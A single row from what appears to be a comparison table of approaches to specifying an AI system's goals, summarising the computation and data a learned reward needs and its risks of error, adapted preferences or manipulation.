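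| Learned reward | Planning, plus working out which reward functions fit the evidence | What actions lead to, and a lot of feedback or behaviour from the person | No public agreement on weights, but the reward may be wrong, reflect adapted preferences or invite manipulation |
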